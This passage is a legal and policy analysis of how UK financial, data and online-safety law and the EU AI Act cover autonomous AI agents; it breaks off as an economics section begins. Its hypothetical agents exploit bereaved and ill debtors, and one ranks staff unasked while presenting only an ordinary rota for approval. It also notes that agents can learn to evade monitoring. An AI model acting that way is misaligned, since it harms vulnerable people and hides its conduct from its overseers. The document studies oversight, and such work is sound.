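UK regulators have begun to collect evidence of how firms behave. In 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, published a long review of AI in consumer finance. The FCA and the Bank of England also surveyed firms about the AI they use. The UK is also a good place to compare types of duty, because its data protection and financial services law rely mainly on outcome duties, while its online platform law relies on a duty of care.

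### Data protection

The UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places its main duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A controller must use data lawfully, fairly and for purposes compatible with the one it collected them for, and must be able to show that it has done so. Reed and colleagues see no basis in these duties for a defence that the agent acted alone. Deploying an agent that can decide for itself how to use personal data is a decision by the firm about how to use the data. Data protection authorities in several European countries have taken the same position.

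The lender in the debt-collection example would probably lose under this regime. Suppose its staff recorded which customers were bereaved or ill so that they could treat them more gently. The agent used the same notes to press those customers harder. The law gives health information extra protection, and the lender's not knowing about the agent's conduct makes no difference to the breach.

The law also requires controllers to build data protection into the design of their systems. Reed and colleagues infer that a firm cannot rely on reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards and must use technical limits on what the agent can process. On that reading, the lender was at fault before the first message went out, because it gave the agent all the notes. This duty suits agents well, since a firm can limit an agent's access to data without predicting its sub-goals. But it covers only personal data,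 so it would not help much with the agent's failure to offer a payment break.

### Financial services

The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. An agent that presses ill customers to pay and hides the option of a payment break does not deliver such outcomes. But the FCA's rulebook interprets the duty by what could reasonably be expected of a prudent firm, so the duty includes a standard of care even though it is worded in terms of outcomes. The lender could argue that a prudent firm would also have missed the agent's tactic, but this would probably fail because the danger is so familiar in debt collection.

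Under the Senior Managers Regime, the FCA can also fine a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in the area that manager runs, provided the FCA shows that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The firm's own liability depends mainly on the result. In November 2026 the FCA reminded firms that both sets of obligations still apply when they use agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

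Reasonable steps are fairly well understood for human collectors, whom a manager trains and supervises by listening to a sample of calls and reading the complaints. They are less settled for an agent. A manager who approved the lender's agent after only a sales demonstration would struggle to show reasonable steps. One who had tested it on old accounts, capped the number of messages it could send and checked a sample every week might have a good defence, even if the lender itself was in breach. Even so, personal liability gives someone inside the firm a strong reason to question the integrator closely.

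### Online safety

The Online Safety Act 2023 covers services where users can encounter content that other users post. Providers must assess the risks of illegal content and of content harmful to children, and take proportionate measures against them. A provider that does this properly has complied even if some illegal content still appears.

The duty therefore depends on providers foreseeing risks, which agents make harder. Providers were already struggling before agents became common. Ofcom, the communications regulator, reviewed the first year of risk assessments and found that many providers had left out important information about governance or had not clearly identified who was responsible for the assessment.

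Agents also raise questions about the Act's scope. Reed and colleagues imagine a company that tells an AI public relations agent to promote its business. The agent prompts the platform's own AI to produce posts, and they ask whether a "user" generated that content. The Act handles this case better than their question suggests, because section 55 includes content that a user generates or shares through an automated tool. The gap is wider where no other user is involved. When Ofcom investigated the platform X, its powers covered the spread of illegal AI-generated images on the platform but not their creation by the standalone Grok service.

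### How guidance and monitoring change the duties

Reed and colleagues argue that outcome duties become less strict once a regulator issues guidance, because enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm which followed the guidance will only have to put matters right for the future. Regulators also ask firms mainly for governance systems, which are procedures for identifying risks, adding safeguards, watching for failures and correcting them. No such system prevents every failure, so a regulator finds it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated one. Reed and colleagues call the resulting standard "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of an absolute duty. They infer this from the wording of policies and rules, and showing how lenient regulators are would require a count of actual penalties.

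In July 2026, UK regulators had little guidance on autonomous AI. The AI guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, predated generative AI. The FCA's *AI in financial services*, published in October 2026, gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and from firms' trials in its AI Lab. *What is the Mills Review?*, a guide by the software vendor Curvestone, quotes some of them. Firms that used AI well kept records of prompts, outputs, model versions and decisions to escalate a problem. Others added governance only after deployment, or did not adapt their monitoring as systems changed. The examples "do not create new requirements", but a firm that follows them will surely point to that if something goes wrong. The ICO is preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which Ashurst expects to raise the standard of compliance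 and possibly to count as evidence in enforcement. Guidance can therefore lead firms to do more and also protect those that follow it.

Firms also have an incentive not to look too closely at their agents. Once the lender finds that its agent is pressuring ill customers, it has to intervene, and the evidence may count against it under several regimes. For example, if a bank finds proof of bias through its monitoring for the FCA, that proof may also reveal a breach of data protection law.

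The incentive not to look for failures is probably weaker under an outcome duty than under a duty of care, because ignorance does not excuse the breach and can only reduce the penalty. The ICO also takes into account whether organisations report their own failures. Curvestone quotes a speech stating that the FCA's existing duty to report major incidents must extend to "significant AI failures and near-misses", but a firm cannot report a near-miss it never noticed. To remove the advantage of not looking, a regulator has to require monitoring and treat its absence as a breach in itself. That would be a process duty, like those in the EU AI Act.

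### The Mills Review and its accountability gap

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. His team invited comments for about four weeks in early 2026 and received 140 written submissions. It held panels, roundtables and focus groups, compared other countries' approaches and used a survey of more than 5,000 UK consumers, according to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026).

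*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) concluded that the regulatory framework is still sound. Respondents wanted to know how to apply the existing rules to AI, and no firm argued for changing the way senior managers are held accountable. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because regulated firms seldom ask for stricter rules and, if outcome duties soften as Reed and colleagues describe, have good reason to like the present ones. UK Finance (2025), the banking trade body, had already warned against introducing rules or guidance on agents prematurely.

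Mills uses five roles to describe what happens to people as AI takes on more work:

- An operator uses AI as a tool.
- A collaborator plans and acts together with it.
- A consultant's role belongs to the AI, which compares options and recommends one while the human decides.
- An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared.
- An observer lets the AI act continuously within agreed limits and monitors the outcomes.

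The lender's manager was an observer and did not pay close attention. Accountability is hardest to trace at the observer end of the range. The Review says that the regulator may be unable to identify who was in fact responsible for the outcomes of AI-mediated decisions, and that the people formally responsible may be unable to exercise "meaningful human control".

This gap is more factual than legal. The FCA could still proceed against the lender and consider the manager's conduct, but it would struggle to find anyone who chose the tactic, and penalising people who could not have prevented a breach does little to prevent the next one. The Review does not settle how far an AI agent's autonomy might excuse a firm and, according to Reed and colleagues, leaves that to a future reform of liability. Mills agrees that the Senior Managers Regime still applies, but expects that firms and regulators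 will have to work out how it operates as AI systems become more autonomous. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the regime and the Consumer Duty to stay unchanged, with clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI.

### Supervision by AI

Mills thinks the biggest change for the FCA will come at the level of the whole financial system. If many firms rely on the same models and data, their systems may behave alike or fail together. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a similar warning from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee in November 2026. The committee said that agents reacting to similar information could make markets more volatile and drain liquidity (the ready supply of cash and willing buyers).

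Ordinary conduct supervision looks at one firm at a time and mostly after the event, so it can miss patterns across firms. Suppose ten lenders buy the same debt-collection agent and each receives six complaints about persistent messages. Each lender might reasonably treat its six complaints as noise, but a supervisor would investigate if it saw all sixty together with the name of the integrator.

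The Review proposes an "Agentic Supervisory Model", in which the FCA would use AI to monitor firms and detect problems across them. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* describes agents that triage firms' submissions and exchange information with other agents, and that could be used in authorisation, supervision and enforcement. The FCA would let AI recommend actions and prepare them for approval, but would not let it act while a human only observes.

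The proposal depends on data that firms may not have, because a supervisory agent needs to know what a firm's agent did, on whose authority and with what result. Reed and colleagues would give human reviewers live access to logs and test results, and possibly the power to suspend a system. They also warn that training can lead agents to find ways around monitoring. If the supervisory agent and the firms' agents use models from the same developer, they may have the same blind spots. Human approval helps only if the approver has the time and skill to disagree, and the FCA would face this problem as well as the firms it supervises.

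### What firms report about their agents

The size of the accountability gap today depends on how much firms let agents do. The Bank of England and the FCA jointly published the fourth official survey of the subject, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey, which included the questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

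| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little live human involvement | 2% |

Firms could choose more than one answer. With 105 firms, 2% is about two. Agents were most common in office productivity and coding. Only 16% of firms used them for automated communication with customers, though planned deployments would raise that to 34%. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within the next year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

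These figures are shares of firms, not shares of AI uses that involve automated decisions. Of the uses counted in the 2024 survey, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Both surveys suggest that agents acting entirely alone are rare in UK finance.

An agent can choose a harmful tactic without exceeding its permissions. The lender's agent had permission to read notes, send messages and offer payment plans, and it did nothing else. The firm could therefore have truthfully reported that its agent acts "within predefined rules", as 46% of the sample did.

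Firms' understanding of their systems is a greater concern than their agents' formal autonomy. In a 2024 survey of 118 firms, nearly half of those using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. In the 2026 survey, only 24% said they understood their third-party systems deeply, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The two questions differ, so the figures do not show that understanding has fallen. But dependence on suppliers appears to have grown, as outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier.

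Written policies were far more common than checks. In the 2026 survey, 94% of firms that completed the full questionnaire had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic reviews or tests for data leakage. Firms may prefer not to know what checks would find, or they may monitor less because monitoring is expensive and the technology is new. These explanations cannot be distinguished from the survey data.

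Firms know whether they have bought AI agents and what they plan to buy, so their self-reports are useful on these points. A firm's admission that it does not fully understand a system is also credible, because it has little to gain from making it. Self-reports are much weaker evidence that firms control their agents. A firm that reports human approval is describing how the process is meant to work, and its approvers may accept everything the agent proposes. A firm also cannot report a harmful sub-goal that it has not discovered.

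The sample also has limits. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* noted that participation was voluntary, and the 105 firms that finished the long questionnaire may be unusually interested in AI. Counting firms also gives a bank with millions of customers the same weight as a small broker. The Bank and the FCA warned against comparing years directly because the respondents and the scope changed.

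### Reaching the suppliers

If four out of five firms rely on what their suppliers tell them, duties on those firms alone may not reach the people who know about the risks. UK financial regulation can reach suppliers through contracts, designation as critical third parties and, for some, licensing requirements.

The FCA's outsourcing rules already require firms to secure terms under which a service provider must cooperate with the regulator, allow access to its data and premises, and disclose any development that could materially affect its ability to do the work effectively and lawfully. The rules bind only the firm, but Reed and colleagues credit them with encouraging providers to offer contracts designed for the financial sector.

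Agents are harder to cover this way, because suppliers will resist promises about behaviour they cannot predict. An auditor with access to premises will also learn little about why a model chose a tactic. A more useful contract term would oblige the integrator to pass on test results, such as evidence that the model exploits signs of distress. Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators publish guidance on what information firms should obtain. The guidance would not bind suppliers, but they would find it harder to refuse requests in negotiations. It would especially help a small lender that would not otherwise know what to ask for.

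Since 2025, the UK has also had a regime for critical third parties. The Treasury can designate a supplier if the failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier has to assess itself every year, test how it would cope with severe scenarios, practise managing incidents and undergo an annual review by regulators. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to come under the regime by the end of the year. The argument for designation is that the market is concentrated. In the 2026 survey, three providers accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships.

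Designation addresses disruption, though, and the lender's agent worked without interruption. A model could nudge every lender's agent towards frightened customers while meeting every reliability target. The Mills Review proposes that the FCA ask the government for stronger powers over critical third parties, which might eventually help. But foreign governments may object when the UK regulates their companies, and Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators have the expertise to interpret everything suppliers would send them.

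Firms need authorisation to carry on regulated financial activities, and authorised firms are themselves subject to the FCA's conduct rules. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Stan (2026) reported in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that calling itself a technology provider does not exempt a company from needing authorisation. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or invest. Some products may need authorisation at launch, and others may come within the rules as they evolve.

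That boundary is difficult to police because agents can set their own sub-goals. If a user tells a household budgeting agent to reduce monthly bills, it might decide to replace an expensive loan, find a lender and submit an application. If the agent's maker has no licence, it may have started arranging credit without deciding to enter that business. The maker could avoid this by blocking loan applications, so the licensing rule gives it a reason to limit the agent's actions in advance. The developer of the underlying model would probably remain outside the boundary, along with much of what it knows.

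### As good as a competent human

Outcome duties apply in the same way to people and software. A duty of reasonable care is harder to apply to software, because judges normally ask what a sensible person would have done in the defendant's place, and they cannot easily imagine themselves as an AI agent. Reed and colleagues therefore propose that an agent should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

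In the lender's case, the proposal's clear advantage is that nobody has to decide what the agent intended or believed. The agent failed the test because a competent collector would not single out grieving customers for repeated demands. The standard also lets courts and regulators use the judgement of experienced people in the trade.

A standard based on human performance is harder to apply to debt collection than to driving. Regulators can use accident rates to compare cars with drivers, but most office work has no agreed measure of quality. An experienced collector reviewing the agent's messages one by one might pass them all, because the problem was how the agent chose the recipients. A reviewer would have to examine the whole set of accounts, which human collectors rarely handle alone.

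Scale causes a further problem. In an invented example, a lender has 10,000 customers in arrears, 500 of them ill or bereaved, shared equally among 20 collectors. In a typical year, one collector bullies his or her 25 vulnerable customers. An agent that replaces the team has a one-in-twenty chance each year of adopting the same tactic, but would then use it on all 500. The expected number of victims is 25 a year in both cases. Many regulators would still prefer the humans, because colleagues may notice one bully and the harm is limited to 25 customers.

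Holding an agent to the standard of a competent human works best as a minimum for individual decisions, with a separate limit on how many people the agent can affect before someone checks its work. That standard may also be too low, because an agent that reads every note could identify vulnerable customers more reliably than a tired debt collector and treat them better. Reed and colleagues expect regulators to raise the standard where performance can be measured and AI outperforms people. They also accept that society might tolerate a slightly lower standard where AI relieves a shortage, for example by shortening the wait for a diagnosis.

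### When the customer owns the agent

All these duties assume that a firm deploys the agent and a customer deals with it. Personal agents, which consumers use to manage their own affairs, reverse that arrangement. On 30 October 2026, the FCA, the ICO, Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer and competition law, issued a joint statement on personal agents as the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The FCA's guidance on authorisation followed in November.

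A consumer who deploys an agent is not a regulated firm and owes the FCA no duty to treat anyone fairly. Unless the conduct rules apply to the company that supplies the agent, they may not apply at all. There is already demand for such agents. Mills found that one in five UK adults were open to letting AI make decisions for them, and that about 26% trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, although few realised that formal routes to redress would not cover that advice.

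Overlapping regimes complicate matters for businesses. As Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) noted, the DRCF's March 2026 discussion paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*, gave the example of a retail assistant that could concern all four DRCF regulators. The CMA has given traders more practical advice. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, it expects people to review an agent's performance regularly and to correct its workflows quickly when the agent breaks the rules, particularly if it deals with vulnerable consumers.

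### Singapore's framework

Singapore took a different approach. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is voluntary and applies across industries. Under the framework, organisations should assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment, make named people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and equip users to act responsibly. Much of the advice is specific to agents, such as restricting the tools and data an agent can reach, choosing the points at which a human must approve an action, and guarding against approvers who trust the system too readily.

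Singapore's advice would have been more useful to the lender beforehand than a duty to deliver good outcomes, because anyone following it would have asked whether a collections agent needed to read about bereavements. Although the advice is clear, it is voluntary. If a Singaporean lender ignored it, the framework could not be enforced against the lender, and customers would have to rely on the country's other laws. The UK's duties are binding, but how they apply to agents is still partly unclear. The FCA's examples of good practice bring the UK somewhat closer to Singapore's approach, but a British firm that disregards them must still comply with the Consumer Duty.

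## Close reading of the EU AI Act: rules drafted before AI agents were in wide use

The UK applies duties that mostly predate AI, whereas the European Union wrote a law specifically for AI, so early that the technology changed during the drafting. The EU AI Act is mainly product law. A company that sells an AI system for certain sensitive uses must build it to required standards and check that it meets them before putting it on the market, much as a lift manufacturer must. Most of these duties concern the process the company follows.

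### From the 2021 proposal to the 2026 delay

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted systems by intended purpose, which made sense for products with one job, such as software that marks exams. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that lawmakers added general-purpose models to the text only late in the negotiations. They gave these models a separate set of rules with little detail and left the rest to a voluntary code of practice, which appeared in July 2025. The Act entered into force in August 2024, before companies used agents widely.

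The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards were late. In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems with the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

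Official guidance has also lagged. The Commission was due to explain by February 2026 which systems count as high-risk, but it did not publish a draft until May (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The draft came out in the same week as the new deadlines (William Fry, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). Enforcement of the Act's transparency rules began on time, on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, 2026, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*), 13 days after the Commission published its guidelines on them (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*).

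### When a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk

The Act doesn't define an agent, but it defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and produces outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that sell agents, says that agents meet every part of that definition. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that the definition covers most agents.

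Suppose an integrator sells a furniture chain an office agent that reads email, searches files, fills in forms and books meetings. The agent runs on another company's model. Under the Act, the integrator is the "provider" of the system and that company is the "provider" of the model, and they have different duties.

Whether the agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines by the integrator's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including recruitment, credit scoring and policing. An agent sold to rank job applicants is therefore high-risk. If the same software only summarises meetings, the main remaining duties concern transparency, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI system.

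It was long unclear whether an integrator could avoid the high-risk duties by not mentioning recruitment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would prevent this. Under the draft, an agent's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the integrator presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help if the advertisements show the agent sorting CVs.

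The draft guidelines would also stop companies from avoiding the high-risk category through design. Adding a human who approves each decision does not by itself make a system low-risk. Several agents that pursue a high-risk purpose through "linked actions" count as one system, so the integrator could not split a recruiting agent into a CV reader, a scorer and a letter writer and argue that each is harmless. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, expected a final version by the end of 2026.

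Nannini and colleagues explain that the integrator therefore has two options. It can exclude recruitment, credit and similar uses everywhere, preferably with technical blocks as well, or it can build the agent to the high-risk standard, which is a lot of work for software that mostly books meetings.

### Who is the provider after a customer repurposes the agent

Suppose the integrator excludes recruitment in every document, and the chain's personnel manager uses the agent to rank 300 applicants anyway. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. The chain would therefore have to manage the system's risks, write its technical documentation, assess whether it conforms to the Act and register it in an EU database, even though it did not build the software.

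The 2026 amendment gives companies in this position some help. The original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. But it owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. An integrator makes almost the same statement to keep a general-purpose agent out of the high-risk category. A carefully drafted exclusion therefore removes both the high-risk obligations and the duty to help, and companies further down the chain take on a provider's duties without the information they need to perform them.

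This result is defensible because a buyer that ignores a clear prohibition should bear the consequences. The threat of becoming a provider may also deter the buyer, though that depends on whether the personnel manager has read the documents. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could clarify what an exclusion has to achieve.

The developer of the underlying model keeps its own duties throughout. Under Commission guidelines, a company that adapts a model becomes a model provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and very few integrators would use nearly that much.

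### What Article 26 requires of the deployer

If the integrator sells the agent for recruitment from the start, the chain is only a deployer. Its main duties are in Article 26:

- It must follow the integrator's instructions for use.
- It must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- It must monitor the agent on the basis of the instructions, and suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities if it sees a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
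- It must keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months.

Gardhouse and colleagues consider these duties too light for the company closest to the agent's actions. They read the Act as requiring an integrator to design oversight measures and tell deployers about them, but not clearly requiring deployers to put them into practice. That may be too pessimistic, because the Act requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures and requires deployers to follow the instructions. A court could well conclude that deployers must carry out the measures.

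A more general complaint, which is harder to answer, is that Article 26 barely addresses the tools, data and permissions a deployer gives its agent. These choices heavily affect what the agent does, so a deployer that monitors its agent exactly as the instructions describe may still miss a risk that its own settings created. The Act also requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start, but this requirement mainly covers public services, credit scoring, and life and health insurance, and does not apply to a private company that uses an agent to hire staff.

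If the lender in the debt-collection example operated in the EU, it might escape Article 26, because Annex III lists the assessment of creditworthiness but not the collection of debts. One of the Act's outright bans is a greater risk to the lender. It forbids AI systems that exploit people's age, disability or particular social or economic situation. The ban applies if a system has the objective "or the effect" of distorting someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, so it could apply even though nobody intended the pressure on ill customers. Nannini and colleagues report that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, considers this ban "particularly relevant" to agents. A court would still have to decide whether bereavement or illness counts as a listed vulnerability and whether unpaid rent is significant harm. But the ban works much like a conduct rule, and it is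 far better suited to dealing with an unexpected sub-goal than the product rules are.

### Where sub-goals escape the scheme

Article 25 deals with people who change a system's purpose, but an agent can change it without being asked. Suppose the furniture chain's manager tells the office agent to plan the December rota. The agent adopts the sub-goal of putting reliable staff on the busy Saturdays, searches two years of email for mentions of lateness and sick leave, and ranks the employees. Under Annex III, allocating work based on individual behaviour is a high-risk use, one that the integrator had excluded and the manager never requested.

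An authority might argue that the chain changed the agent's purpose by using the rota. The chain would then have become a provider without knowing it, and could not have done the required checks beforehand. The Act recognises "reasonably foreseeable misuse" outside a system's intended purpose, but the duty to assess such misuse applies only to systems that are already high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues make the general point that an agent's risks can grow with its tools and surroundings while the legal duties attached to it stay the same.

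Article 14, on human oversight, requires that people be able to understand, override and stop high-risk systems, if necessary with a "stop" button that brings the system to a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues object that someone must specify the triggers for an automatic shutdown in advance, and that some actions leave no safe state to return to. If the agent has sent 280 rejection letters by the time the manager looks, stopping it does not undo the rejections. Closer supervision would catch the mistake but remove much of the reason for using an agent.

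Nannini and colleagues find Article 14 more workable, because it requires oversight only in proportion to the risk. A company could require approval before risky and irreversible actions, review the rest later, and let the agent continue with steps that do not depend on the one awaiting approval. Nannini and colleagues also want controls outside the model, like the API limits that Desai and Riedl recommend, because a model that has learned to evade its overseers may do so even when instructed not to.

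This is good advice, and a block on personnel emails would have prevented the ranking in the rota example. But requiring approval before risky actions works only when someone recognises the action as risky. The agent ranked the staff internally and submitted only an ordinary-looking rota for approval.

The Act also relies on an assessment before sale, but an agent's behaviour can shift afterwards as its interactions accumulate, even if nobody alters the software. Reed and colleagues call this "runtime behavioural drift", a term they take from Nannini and colleagues. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. It is hard to say when drift becomes such a change.

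Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements" of the Act. Companies therefore could not lawfully sell such agents for high-risk uses once the duties apply. Nannini and colleagues are more confident than Gardhouse and colleagues that the Act covers agents, but they reach the harsher practical conclusion. Gardhouse and colleagues see the problem as how well the Act fits agents, not whether it covers them, which is compatible with that conclusion. The two papers differ mainly in their recommendations. Nannini and colleagues tell companies to list everything their agent can do, the data and systems it touches, and the people it affects, while Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to watch agents in operation.

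Keeping untraceable agents out of recruitment may be what the legislators would have wanted. But the Act would be failing if it also kept out well-behaved agents because there is no accepted way to prove that they behave well.

### Later rules fit agents better

The high-risk rules require "an appropriate level of accuracy", robustness and consistent performance. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these measures suit a credit-scoring model, because a tester can compare its predictions with what borrowers did. They suit an agent much less well, because some tasks, such as allocating scarce housing assistance, may have no single correct answer to measure it against.

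The main example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock to demand, but it sold metal cubes below cost and let employees talk it into discounts. When the Wall Street Journal later tried an improved version, the agent lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Testing the accuracy of separate answers would have revealed little of this, because the problems came from how the agent dealt with people over several weeks.

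The code of practice for general-purpose models, finished four years after the original proposal, handles agents better. Developers that follow it have to test their most capable models together with the tools an agent would use, in tests open-ended enough to reveal unexpected abilities. The developers must always assess four risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also leave a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.

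Gardhouse and colleagues still see gaps in the code. Its safeguards work better against a single harmful request than against an agent that slowly adopts a bad strategy, and it gives little guidance on how to supervise an agent. Even so, the comparison suggests that waiting improved the rules. Unlike the older product rules, however, the code is voluntary. A developer that rejects it must still meet the Act's general duties for its models, but may choose how.

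### Self-assessment and industry standards

Under the Act, companies do most of the checking themselves. The integrator decides whether its agent is high-risk, which duties apply and whether it has met them. Regulators do not approve systems before sale, and only a few need an outside assessor.

Even experts find the classification difficult. In a study by the AppliedAI Initiative, which Gardhouse and colleagues cite, experts could not clearly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The study dates from March 2023, before the Act was final and three years before the draft guidelines, so the share may be lower now. Agents add new borderline cases. For example, it is unclear whether an agent that trains a company's own staff is a high-risk educational system.

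Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's general language into terms an engineer can apply, and a company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act. A European committee whose members come largely from industry writes these standards. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the standard on accuracy provides metrics and methods but sets no minimum level of accuracy.

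Nannini and colleagues are more hopeful about the standards because the risk management draft takes a system's autonomy into account. They also report more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of that draft. The Future Society, a policy organisation, has predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Gardhouse and Oueslati both work there, so this prediction adds little independent support to their criticism.

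The code of practice has a similar weakness. More than a thousand people and organisations took part in the drafting, but critics complained that large American developers had privileged access near the end. The text often calls for "appropriate" or "state of the art" measures and leaves developers to choose and justify them. For instance, it mentions ways of identifying agents and monitoring incidents but does not require either.

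### Divided enforcement and scarce staff

National authorities supervise high-risk systems, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. If the furniture chain's agent runs on another company's model, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. If one company built both, the 2026 amendment makes the AI Office responsible for both, though it may still need national authorities to take coercive measures.

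This arrangement can make an agent's failures hard to investigate. Providers must report a serious incident once they can link it causally to their system or model, but the cause may lie in the combination of model, tools and settings. Companies that make only the tools usually fall outside the Act's main categories. The Act itself gives people who are harmed no right to sue, so nearly all its enforcement depends on the authorities, although other laws may allow such suits.

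The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units with many other tasks. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the code had recommended 100 for the safety unit. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models almost entirely for risks from agents, employs 30 people for that work alone. The comparison shows that a small team can do serious evaluations, but METR does not have to enforce a law as well. Pay makes recruitment harder:

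| Employer | Base pay for technical specialists |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000–$422,000, sometimes over $724,000 |

A Commission spokesperson said in September 2026 that the EU had "everything in place", after Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that models under test had reached real companies' systems (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission says developers' duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. But the AI Office's strongest powers are to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about how they apply to an unreleased model. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the legal powers are sufficient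 but that the Office lacks political backing, resources and expertise.

### How far the Act has adapted

The Act's defenders can reply that its drafters expected the technology to change. The Act uses broad definitions, leaves technical detail to standards that committees can revise, and requires the Commission to review the list of high-risk uses every year. The Commission can add uses to that list without a new law.

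The Act's definitions cover agents without amendment. The draft guidelines also adapt the Act by interpreting its existing text to deal with vague marketing and systems split into separate parts. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons called the treatment of linked components a "particularly helpful signal" for agents. But in early 2026 the AI Office still had no dedicated guidance on agents, and its help desk described its own views on them as preliminary. The standards are still unfinished more than two years after the Act entered into force, so they have not yet helped anyone comply.

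The review clause lets the Commission add high-risk uses only within the eight existing areas. It could probably add debt collection, which is close to credit scoring, but it could not classify an agent as high-risk because of its autonomy or permissions. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes five levels of autonomy for deciding who is liable. Using such levels to decide which agents are high-risk would require new legislation. The EU's 2026 legislation improved cooperation between providers and centralised some enforcement, but its main response to the delays was to postpone the duties.

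Postponement has some merit, because the standards committee can now consider agents that companies use. It also means that no authority has yet enforced the high-risk duties, so both the criticism and the defence of them rest on readings of the text. Meanwhile, companies are building agents into their work, and the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market at a cut-off date unless their design later changes significantly. Drift alone may not count as a change of design. Most integrators often replace the underlying model and will probably lose the exemption when they do, but a company that leaves an old agent running might keep the exemption for years.

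## Economic models: when to make rules and when to rely on liability

The EU set its duties for high-risk AI in advance and then postponed them. The United States relies mainly on lawsuits and enforcement after harm has occurred. Economists have compared these approaches for decades, usually for cars, factories or hazardous waste. Their models show which facts the choice between them depends on, and sometimes how large a quantity must be to change that choice, but they can't show how dangerous AI agents are.

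### Shavell's four factors

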